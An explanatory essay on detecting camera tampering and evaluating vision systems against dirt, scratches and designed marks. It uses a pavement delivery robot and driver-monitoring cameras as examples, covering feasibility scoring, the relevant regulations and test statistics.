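Here $T$ measures a feature of the current image, $F$ predicts its normal value from the reference images, and $D$ is the difference between the measured and predicted values. The software raises an alarm when $R$ exceeds a threshold.

Covering the lens removes edges and concentrates the brightness values in a narrow range. Entropy is one way to measure that range: $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of pixels with brightness $k$. An all-black image has an entropy of 0, while one with pixels spread evenly across 256 levels has an entropy of 5.5. Poor focus leaves edges in place but makes the change in brightness across them more gradual. If someone turns the camera, the edges shift together, and software can estimate the shift by matching blocks of the old and new images.

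Changes in light and weather cause many false alarms in tamper detection, and a lorry parked in front of the camera looks much like a covered lens. Lee, Lee and Lim (2015), in *Unified Camera Tamper Detection Based on Edge and Object Information*, measured the share of background edges that had disappeared, ignoring the edges of foreground objects. Their software compared this share with its recent average and adjusted the threshold to the camera's surroundings.

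Gradual changes are harder to detect. Many systems slowly replace their reference images with recent ones to adapt to changing daylight. If dirt builds up over weeks, or someone adds a little at a time, the software may treat the dirty view as normal. Keeping a few pictures from the day of installation would provide a fixed comparison.

These methods are also poorly suited to designed marks. A 1 mm dot on the small camera's cover dims part of the image by about 11% but leaves the edges in the image sharp, so an edge detector would have little to detect. A light-triggered scratch may be almost invisible in every daytime check. An attacker who knows how the detector works can also choose a mark that stays below its threshold.

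Cars need other methods because their surroundings change constantly. A soiling classifier is a neural network trained to detect dirt on the lens, using pictures in which people have marked the dirty areas. It typically divides the picture into tiles and labels each one clean or soiled, often with separate labels for dirt that blocks the view and water that only distorts it. It doesn't need a reference picture of the scene, but it may miss unfamiliar marks, such as a faint printed dot. A car can also check for anything that stays in the same place in the picture while the scene moves. Gu and colleagues used this method to recover a camcorder's dirt pattern from five minutes of video.

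Published test sets can be used to compare detectors, but they don't show how often a detector will give false alarms in service. The University of Houston's *UHCTD* contains more than 26 gigabytes of data from two outdoor cameras. Its covered, blurred and moved views were created by software from real footage. The university used it to benchmark four standard neural network designs. A network that does well on these two cameras' views could do badly on a third, and simulated tampering may be easier or harder to recognise than a real hand or cobweb on the lens.

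Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of ordinary video. Lee and colleagues ran their detector on 24-hour recordings without tampering, which are much more informative than short clips because they include dawn, dusk and night. But to show with 95% confidence that a camera gives a false alarm on fewer than 0.1% of days, an evaluator needs about 3,000 camera-days without a false alarm. That would take more than four years with two cameras or three days with 1,000. The three days would have to include typical weather, since one storm could set off hundreds of alarms at once.

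### Seals, housings and inspection

A seal can reveal tampering without any analysis of the picture. Someone who opens a sealed housing has to break the seal or replace it with a copy, so seals usually carry unique marks that an inspector can check. A tamper-indicating housing similarly has surfaces that show damage if someone cuts or drills them. But someone can scratch the outside of the window or put a sticker on it without breaking the seal, so an inspector also has to examine the glass, preferably with a bright light at several angles.

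Seals matter most when the building's owner is the suspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) places cameras in nuclear facilities to check that states don't secretly divert nuclear material. The facility's staff control the rooms, lighting and electricity, and may be alone with a camera for months between inspections. The agency therefore relies on sealed, tamper-indicating enclosures and on digital signatures, which show whether someone has replaced or edited the images. Inspectors also look for gaps in the recording.

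A digital signature proves only that an image came from a particular camera and that nobody has changed it since. A picture taken through a smeared window, or of a staged scene, would still have a valid signature. A seal also cannot prevent anyone from taking the camera away. In June 2022, Iran openly removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras. That left the agency without pictures, but it knew exactly when the recording had stopped and who was responsible. In this setting a missing picture is evidence, whereas the owner of a shop camera may never find out why it failed.

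Like the staff of a nuclear plant, Tesla drivers who block the cabin camera control the place where it works and have a reason to defeat it. A seal on the camera would do little, because a driver can cover the lens with a banknote without opening anything. The car can still treat a missing view as a violation, as nuclear inspectors do.

### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose an organisation checks 10,000 cameras once a day. Its detector recognises 95% of tampered cameras and gives a false alarm for 0.1% of normal ones. People tamper with one camera per 100,000 camera-days, or one every ten days across the whole network. The organisation will get about ten false alarms a day and 0.095 real ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is

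$$\frac{0.095}{0.095 + 10} \approx 0.94\%,$$

or about one in a hundred.

If half the test images showed tampering, the same detector would be right in 99.9% of its alarms. In service, catching every tampered camera would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.94% to 0.99%, so the organisation would do much better to reduce false alarms.

A second check can do this if it fails for different reasons than the first. If it also recognises 95% of tampering and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, the organisation gets 0.09 real alarms a day and 0.1 false ones, so nearly half are real. This would not work if the same sunset could trigger both checks. Waiting an hour and looking again is often a useful second check because glare, unlike paint, goes away, though the delay may give a burglar time to leave.

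The right response also depends on how common tampering is at the site. If people tamper with one camera per 1,000 camera-days, about half of the original detector's alarms would be real without a second check. One real alarm in a hundred may be acceptable if a guard can check a camera's picture in two minutes, since ten alarms a day would take 20 minutes. The same false-alarm rate would be unacceptable if every alarm stopped a car on a motorway.

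### What to do when an alarm sounds

A car travelling at 30 mph covers 13 metres every second, so a warning just before impact is of little use, as in some of the crashes in the Tesla investigation. The best time to check a camera is before the journey, when the parked car can compare the view with pictures from its last trip. Most people who tamper with someone else's car will do it while the car is parked, so this check would often come soon after the damage. It can still miss some damage, such as a scratch that shows up only after dark.

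Once the car is moving, it can slow down, rely on other sensors, ask a person to take over or stop. Let $H$ be the expected harm from continuing with a tampered camera and $S$ the harm from stopping for no reason. If stopping would prevent that harm, and $p$ is the chance that the alarm is real, the car should stop only if

$$pH > (1-p)S.$$

With the alarm in the earlier example, $H$ would have to be at least 105 times as large as $S$. After the second check, $H$ would only have to be slightly larger than $S$. This is a good reason to begin with responses that cause little disruption, such as slowing down, washing the lens and comparing the picture with other sensors. Washing also helps identify the problem, because it removes mud but not scratches.

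Zhou and colleagues recommend that systems estimate how reliable each sensor is, check whether the sensors agree and switch smoothly to the others if one fails. Their results show that developers have to design and test the car to work without the camera, because a network that depends on the camera to find objects can't drive safely on radar once it has failed. The remaining sensors may be good enough only for pulling over slowly.

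A forced stop can also be the attacker's aim. Zhang and colleagues list needless braking and stalling, along with collisions, among the physical consequences of sensor attacks. Someone who wants to rob a delivery vehicle or trap a taxi passenger only needs to make the vehicle stop. If a detector halts it whenever the camera lens is dirty, the attacker can simply spray mud on the lens, without any knowledge of the network. A more sensitive detector would make the car safer against a scratch that shifts its distance estimates, but easier to stop with mud.

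The same problem affects doors and security systems. If a lock opens when its camera fails, so that people can escape in a fire, an intruder can get in by covering the lens. If it stays shut, anyone can lock the staff out the same way. A building can avoid both problems with an inside handle that always opens the door, and a key or a guard to let staff in from outside when the camera fails. Similarly, a vehicle can keep enough independent sensing to reach a safe place, so that an attacker can't decide where it stops by covering one camera.

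## Choosing the changes to test for a given deployment

An evaluator who has to approve one machine for one job can use parts of all four views. The likely attackers determine which actions to consider, and photographs taken through the actual camera show what those actions do to the image. Records of ordinary use supply the dirt and wear. A norm-bounded test is still a quick way to compare versions of a network before anyone scratches a lens. The work falls into eight steps:

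1. List everyone who can reach the camera, and for how long.
2. Write down what each of them wants.
3. Find the cheapest actions that would achieve it.
4. Make those changes to the actual camera, photograph the results and model them.
5. Add ordinary dirt and wear.
6. Hold back some kinds of change that the developers never see.
7. Attack the finished system again, with knowledge of its defences.
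8. Measure what the machine does, not only what the network reports.

One example is a delivery robot that carries groceries along pavements and crosses side roads. It uses a single camera, mounted at about knee height behind a clear plastic cover, to detect pedestrians and estimate the distance to approaching cars. The robot often waits unattended outside shops and homes. All the scores and results for this robot are illustrative, not measurements.

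### Who can reach the robot's camera

| Person | Access | Goal | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | A minute or two | Take the groceries | Tip the robot over, or cover the camera so that it halts |
| Passing vandal | Seconds | Amusement | Paint, mud or a key dragged across the cover |
| Depot worker | Hours, in private | A stoppage nobody can blame on them | A greasy smear |
| Saboteur | A few minutes, on many days | A road accident that looks like a fault | A designed scratch or sticker |

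The thief can steal from the robot without fooling the network, so the useful test for this attacker is whether a halted robot keeps its lid locked and calls for help. The saboteur could push the robot into the road, but witnesses would see that the robot was not at fault. Only the saboteur has much reason to design a mark to fool the network, and the robot's deployment gives this attacker access to the camera. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* assumes an attacker who can spend as much time alone with the camera as routine parking or servicing would allow.

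The evaluator also needs to decide how much each kind of error matters. Gilmer and colleagues recommend stating these weights openly, and note that a spam filter does more harm by losing an important email than by letting some spam through. For the robot, crossing in front of a car is far worse than stopping for no reason.

### Rating how feasible each change is

ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, includes a method for rating attacks that would also work for a pavement robot. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems (2023)* traces this method to ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The analyst scores five kinds of effort that an attack requires and adds them up. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, reproduce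 the scores:

| Factor | Scores |
|---|---|
| Time | 1 week 0; 1 month 1; 6 months 4; 3 years 10; 10 years 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; made to order 7; several made-to-order items 9 |

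A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The time includes finding the weakness as well as carrying out the attack, so a scratch that takes three minutes to engrave may still score for months of design work. The robot's ratings might look like this:

| Change | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
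| Paint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |
| Smear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |
| Random scratch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |
| Optimised scratch | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 21 | Low |
| Optimised sticker | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 18 | Medium |

Anyone who is briefly unobserved can make the first three changes with things they already own. The optimised scratch requires expertise, some details of the camera, a tool that engraves at the right angle and a few minutes beside the robot. The sticker can be made with a printer and applied in a few seconds, but Li and colleagues designed theirs with full access to the network, which a manufacturer would normally keep confidential.

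Small changes in judgement can move an attack into another band. If an evaluator scores knowledge as 0 because the camera's specifications are public, and thinks a month is long enough for the design, the optimised scratch scores 15 and is rated medium. If somebody publishes a finished design, the next attacker needs no expertise and hardly any time, so the scratch scores 8, the sticker scores 1, and both are rated high. The rating describes the first attacker's effort, so an evaluator should ask how long it will stay accurate.

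The rating also depends on the method. HEAVENS, another scheme that car companies use, leaves out time and scores the other four factors from 0 to 3. With the same judgements about the attacker, it would give the optimised scratch a 6, which is medium. ISO/SAE 21434 also allows a much simpler rating based only on the attacker's distance from the target, which would put all five changes in the same band because each involves touching the camera. *PSP Framework (2023)* argues that the fixed weights in ISO/SAE 21434 can produce misleading results because analysts can't adjust them to the system they are assessing.

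Röttgermann and colleagues expect different experts to choose different scores, and point out that a numerical scheme can't remove this uncertainty. One precaution is to have two people rate each attack separately and then discuss their differences. Zhang and colleagues did this when they mapped how sensor errors spread through a vehicle.

The standard bases risk on both an attack's feasibility and the harm it would do, so a difficult attack that could kill someone may deserve a test before an easy one that wastes an hour. For the robot, the ratings are better used to decide what to test first than to exclude the optimised scratch.

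### What regulations and standards require

Carmakers are legally required to assess and test for attacks. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit. It probably doesn't cover a pavement robot, but it does cover a camera that monitors a car's driver.

Under the regulation, a manufacturer must assess the risks to the vehicle exhaustively, protect it against the risks it finds and do "appropriate and sufficient testing" before approval. The approval authority must also test a vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer, and concentrate on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. If the manufacturer rates an optimised scratch as a low risk, the authority may never test for one.

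The regulation requires every assessment to consider a list of threats, including manipulation of the information a sensor collects. Its example is a magnet that disturbs a sensor on the gearbox. Like the magnet, a scratch on a camera cover changes what the sensor measures without altering its electronics, which is a good reason to include scratched covers in the assessment. A manufacturer could object that the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a plastic cover is neither. Even if scratches are included, the regulation lists only a general protection against this threat, "measures to prevent and detect unauthorized access", and doesn't specify any image changes for a camera test.

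*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Its fourth paragraph concerns errors and faults, including those that arise in the system's surroundings, and would cover mud from a puddle. Its fifth concerns attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit the system's vulnerabilities, which would include a designed sticker, and calls for measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (2025)* similarly distinguishes natural robustness, which often concerns data unlike the training data, from adversarial robustness.

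Article 15 doesn't name a perturbation set either. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways to measure robustness. A manufacturer can therefore choose its own test set if it can justify the choice.

Standards may eventually add detail. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is the May draft of prEN 18282, a European standard on cybersecurity for AI systems. The public could comment on it from 15 May to 14 July, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026). DIN, the German standards institute, says on its project page that the standard covers adversarial examples and will provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a protection is adequate. DIN also says the standard is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to list particular camera changes such as smears and scratches.

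Anyone who asked for such a list during the comment period may have to wait. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that AI standards can skip the final vote if the enquiry has a positive outcome, in which case the committee deals with the comments in the next version.

### Building the test set on the actual camera

The evaluator makes each change on spare covers and photographs the same scenes through marked and clean covers. Two cameras side by side can record both views at once, but the estimates from their images will differ slightly even when both covers are clean. As in the clean-cover control of *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, the evaluator should measure that difference and how much the estimates vary from frame to frame. A shift is likely to be an effect of the mark only if it falls outside the range of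 this normal variation.

The robot's photographs should include low sun and oncoming headlights, which shine almost straight into a camera at knee height. The evaluator can then use the photographs to fit a formula or train a learned set, search it for more damaging marks, and make the worst ones on real covers. If a mark does harm only in simulation, the evaluator has reason to correct the simulation.

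The best source of ordinary wear is covers from robots that have been in service for several months. The evaluator should collect every cover from a random sample of robots, because drivers and depot staff will tend to send in only the worst ones. Some of these covers may carry deliberate damage that nobody noticed, but they still belong in the sample because the robot has to cope with those marks too.

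The developers can train on the smears and stickers while a separate team holds back the scratches and headlight recordings for testing. If the robot fails on scratches and the developers fix the problem, scratches are no longer an unseen kind of change, so the next release needs to be tested on a new one, such as water drops or an added lens. The distance measure that Mintun, Kirillov and Xie developed for corruption benchmarks could show whether the new kind really differs from the training images. The training and test sets also need different street scenes, as in the scratch study's test on unseen vehicles.

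The last attacks should target the finished robot, including any dirt detector and any retraining. Gilmer and colleagues describe a sign that the search for attacks is too weak, which they call hardness inversion. A system appears more robust against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, even though the stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one. For example, an attacker who can choose any scratch could choose any of the random ones, so if the most harmful scratch found by the search does less harm than the worst random scratch on the same recordings, the evaluator needs to search harder.

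### Measuring what the robot does

The same distance error can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. The robot travels at 1.5 metres a second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, so it stops in 0.75 metres. Suppose a mark makes it overestimate distances by 30%. If it brakes when a pedestrian seems 1.5 metres away, the pedestrian is actually 1.15 metres away, and the robot still stops with 40 centimetres to spare.

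At a side road 6 metres wide, the robot needs four seconds to cross. A car 30 metres away at 20 mph will arrive in 3.4 seconds, so the robot should wait. With the same 30% error, the car seems to be 39 metres away and 4.4 seconds from the crossing, so the robot sets off. Requiring a two-second margin for every crossing would prevent this accident without changing the network.

The evaluator should therefore count unsafe crossings, meaning those the robot begins when a car would reach it before it got across. The evaluator can count them in simulation first, then repeat some cases on a closed road. Occasional errors still matter because the robot decides to cross only once, and a brief error at that moment may be enough to cause an unsafe crossing. Zhang and colleagues rate an attack's continuity as no better than medium if it succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames, but they also note that object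 tracking can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one.

### Average, worst and weighted results

Let $L(p)$ be the number of unsafe crossings per 10,000 when the camera carries mark $p$, averaged over many roads and lighting conditions. A test can report the average over the marks that occur in ordinary use, with $Q$ as their distribution, or the worst result within a set $P$:

$$L_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\big[L(p)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_{\text{worst}} = \max_{p\in P} L(p).$$

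The average includes clean covers. A weighted measure combines the two results. For each kind of attacker $k$, the evaluator finds the worst result within the set $P_k$ of marks that this attacker could make, and multiplies it by $w_k$, the share of operating time in which a robot carries that attacker's mark. The remaining share, $w_0$, is ordinary use:

$$L_{\text{weighted}} = w_0\,\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\big[L(p)\big] + \sum_k w_k \max_{p\in P_k} L(p).$$

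Suppose the manufacturer has to choose between its original software and a version that it retrained on optimised marks. The evaluator designs new optimised marks against each version and gets these results:

| Cover | Original: unsafe crossings per 10,000 | Retrained: unsafe crossings per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 4 |
| Paint | 0 | 0 |
| Smear | 20 | 22 |
| Random scratch | 3 | 5 |
| Optimised scratch | 900 | 200 |
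| Optimised sticker | 700 | 150 |

In ordinary use, 97% of covers are clean, 2% have smears and 1% have random scratches. Vandals can leave paint, smears or random scratches, and smears are the worst. For the weighted measure, suppose vandals' marks are present 1% of the time. Saboteurs use the optimised scratch.

| Changes in the test | Original | Retrained | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ordinary use | 2.4 | 4.4 | Original |
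| Worst change with high feasibility | 20 | 22 | Original |
| Worst change with high or medium feasibility | 700 | 150 | Retrained |
| Worst of all five changes | 900 | 200 | Retrained |
| Weighted, saboteurs' marks present 0.1% of the time | 3.4 | 4.7 | Original |
| Weighted, saboteurs' marks present 0.5% of the time | 7.0 | 5.5 | Retrained |

The robot and its software are the same in every row, so the verdict differs only because of which changes are tested and how they are weighted. The two versions tie when about 0.28% of robots carry an optimised scratch. Nobody knows that share precisely, but the evaluator only has to judge whether it is above or below 0.28%.

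This is easier to see on a graph, where each version's weighted result is a straight line plotted against the share of attackers. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce such a graph for three networks. One of them is not the best choice at any share of attackers, although it beats one rival on ordinary images and the other under attack.

How often the company replaces camera covers can also change which software is better. Suppose saboteurs mark one robot in 1,000 each month. If the company replaces every cover monthly, a mark lasts half a month on average, so 0.05% of robots carry one at any time, and the original software is better. If it replaces them yearly, the share is about 0.6%, and the retrained version is better.

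The result also assumes that retraining works, but it hardly worked in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*. If retraining reduced the robot's unsafe crossings only from 900 to 850, it would not be worthwhile unless nearly 4% of robots carried an optimised scratch.

The figure for vandals is pessimistic because it uses the worst smear, and a passer-by doesn't test several smears and keep the most harmful. An average over their smears would be more realistic. Paint gets a perfect score only because the robot halts and so never crosses unsafely. The thief wants it to halt, so the evaluator needs to count stranded robots and stolen loads separately.

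### What zero failures can prove

Suppose the evaluator makes 300 random scratches on separate covers, and none causes an unacceptable number of unsafe crossings. If a share $f$ of all such scratches were dangerous, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent trials would be $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5%, as with the error-free kilometres in road testing, gives the largest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

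$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of random scratches are dangerous. A single failure would raise the limit to about 4.7/$n$, or 1.6%.

The trials have to be independent and use scratches like those that occur in service. Repeated frames through one scratch therefore count as one trial, and scratches all made by the same person with the same key are a poor sample.

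Passing every random trial does not show how a system would handle the worst scratch. Random trials will usually miss a dangerous scratch that is very rare, but a saboteur could still find it by using the result of each attempt to decide what to try next. More random trials would lower the upper bound on how common dangerous scratches are, but would never show that none exists.

The evaluator can test simple marks systematically. A single straight scratch, for example, is defined by its angle and its offset from the centre. With 36 angles, five degrees apart, and 21 offsets, the evaluator has to simulate only 756 scratches. In the scratch study, a scratch whose angle was off by five degrees kept most of its effect on one depth network, which suggests that a much worse scratch is unlikely to lie between two neighbouring angles. The evaluator would have to check that this also holds for the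 robot's network and for the offsets. Testing two scratches at once would require about 285,000 combinations.

### When the user is the attacker

An attacker has unlimited time and privacy to tamper with a camera that monitors a car's driver. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a banknote over the lens, sunglasses or a doll's head in front of the camera would each score 0. An optimised sticker might score 17 (medium) if the driver had to design it, but 0 if the driver bought it ready-made. These scores are also illustrative.

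The evaluator can group the cheap actions by how they change the picture. A banknote or tape over the camera blocks its view of the driver, which tests whether the car treats a missing view as inattention. Sunglasses hide the eyes but leave the head visible, and many drivers wear them for ordinary reasons. A doll's head or a photograph shows the camera a fake driver, which the network has to distinguish from a real one. The evaluator should measure how many minutes the car keeps steering while nobody watches the road.

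Suppose the system recognises 99% of inattentive drivers in sunlight, in darkness and with a slightly dirty lens. It passes a test of ordinary conditions. But if the car carries on when the camera can't see the driver, the system fails when the evaluator covers the lens with a banknote. Changing how the car responds to a blocked camera would fix that failure, but the system might still fail if the test included a doll's head.

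Zero failures in random trials are less reassuring here because drivers can keep trying, and many drivers trying objects at random are together carrying out a search. Suppose 0.5% of household objects fool the camera. A test of 300 randomly chosen objects would have about a 22% chance of finding none of them. If 1,000 drivers each tried one object at random, about five would succeed, and a single video could show everyone else how.

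The weights also change, because a stranger's scratch may affect one car for a few months, while a driver can cover the camera on every trip. If one driver in 500 covers it on every trip, the attack is present about 0.2% of the time, mostly when the driver is not watching the road.

The rules fit this attacker poorly. The protection that UNECE lists against sensor manipulation concerns unauthorised access, but owners have authorised access to their own cars. Even where Article 15 of the AI Act applies, its fifth paragraph covers "unauthorised third parties", which doesn't naturally describe the person using the system. The fourth paragraph may come closer, since it mentions errors that arise from interaction with people. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate alterations. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy each of these texts, read narrowly, without testing the banknote that drivers already use.
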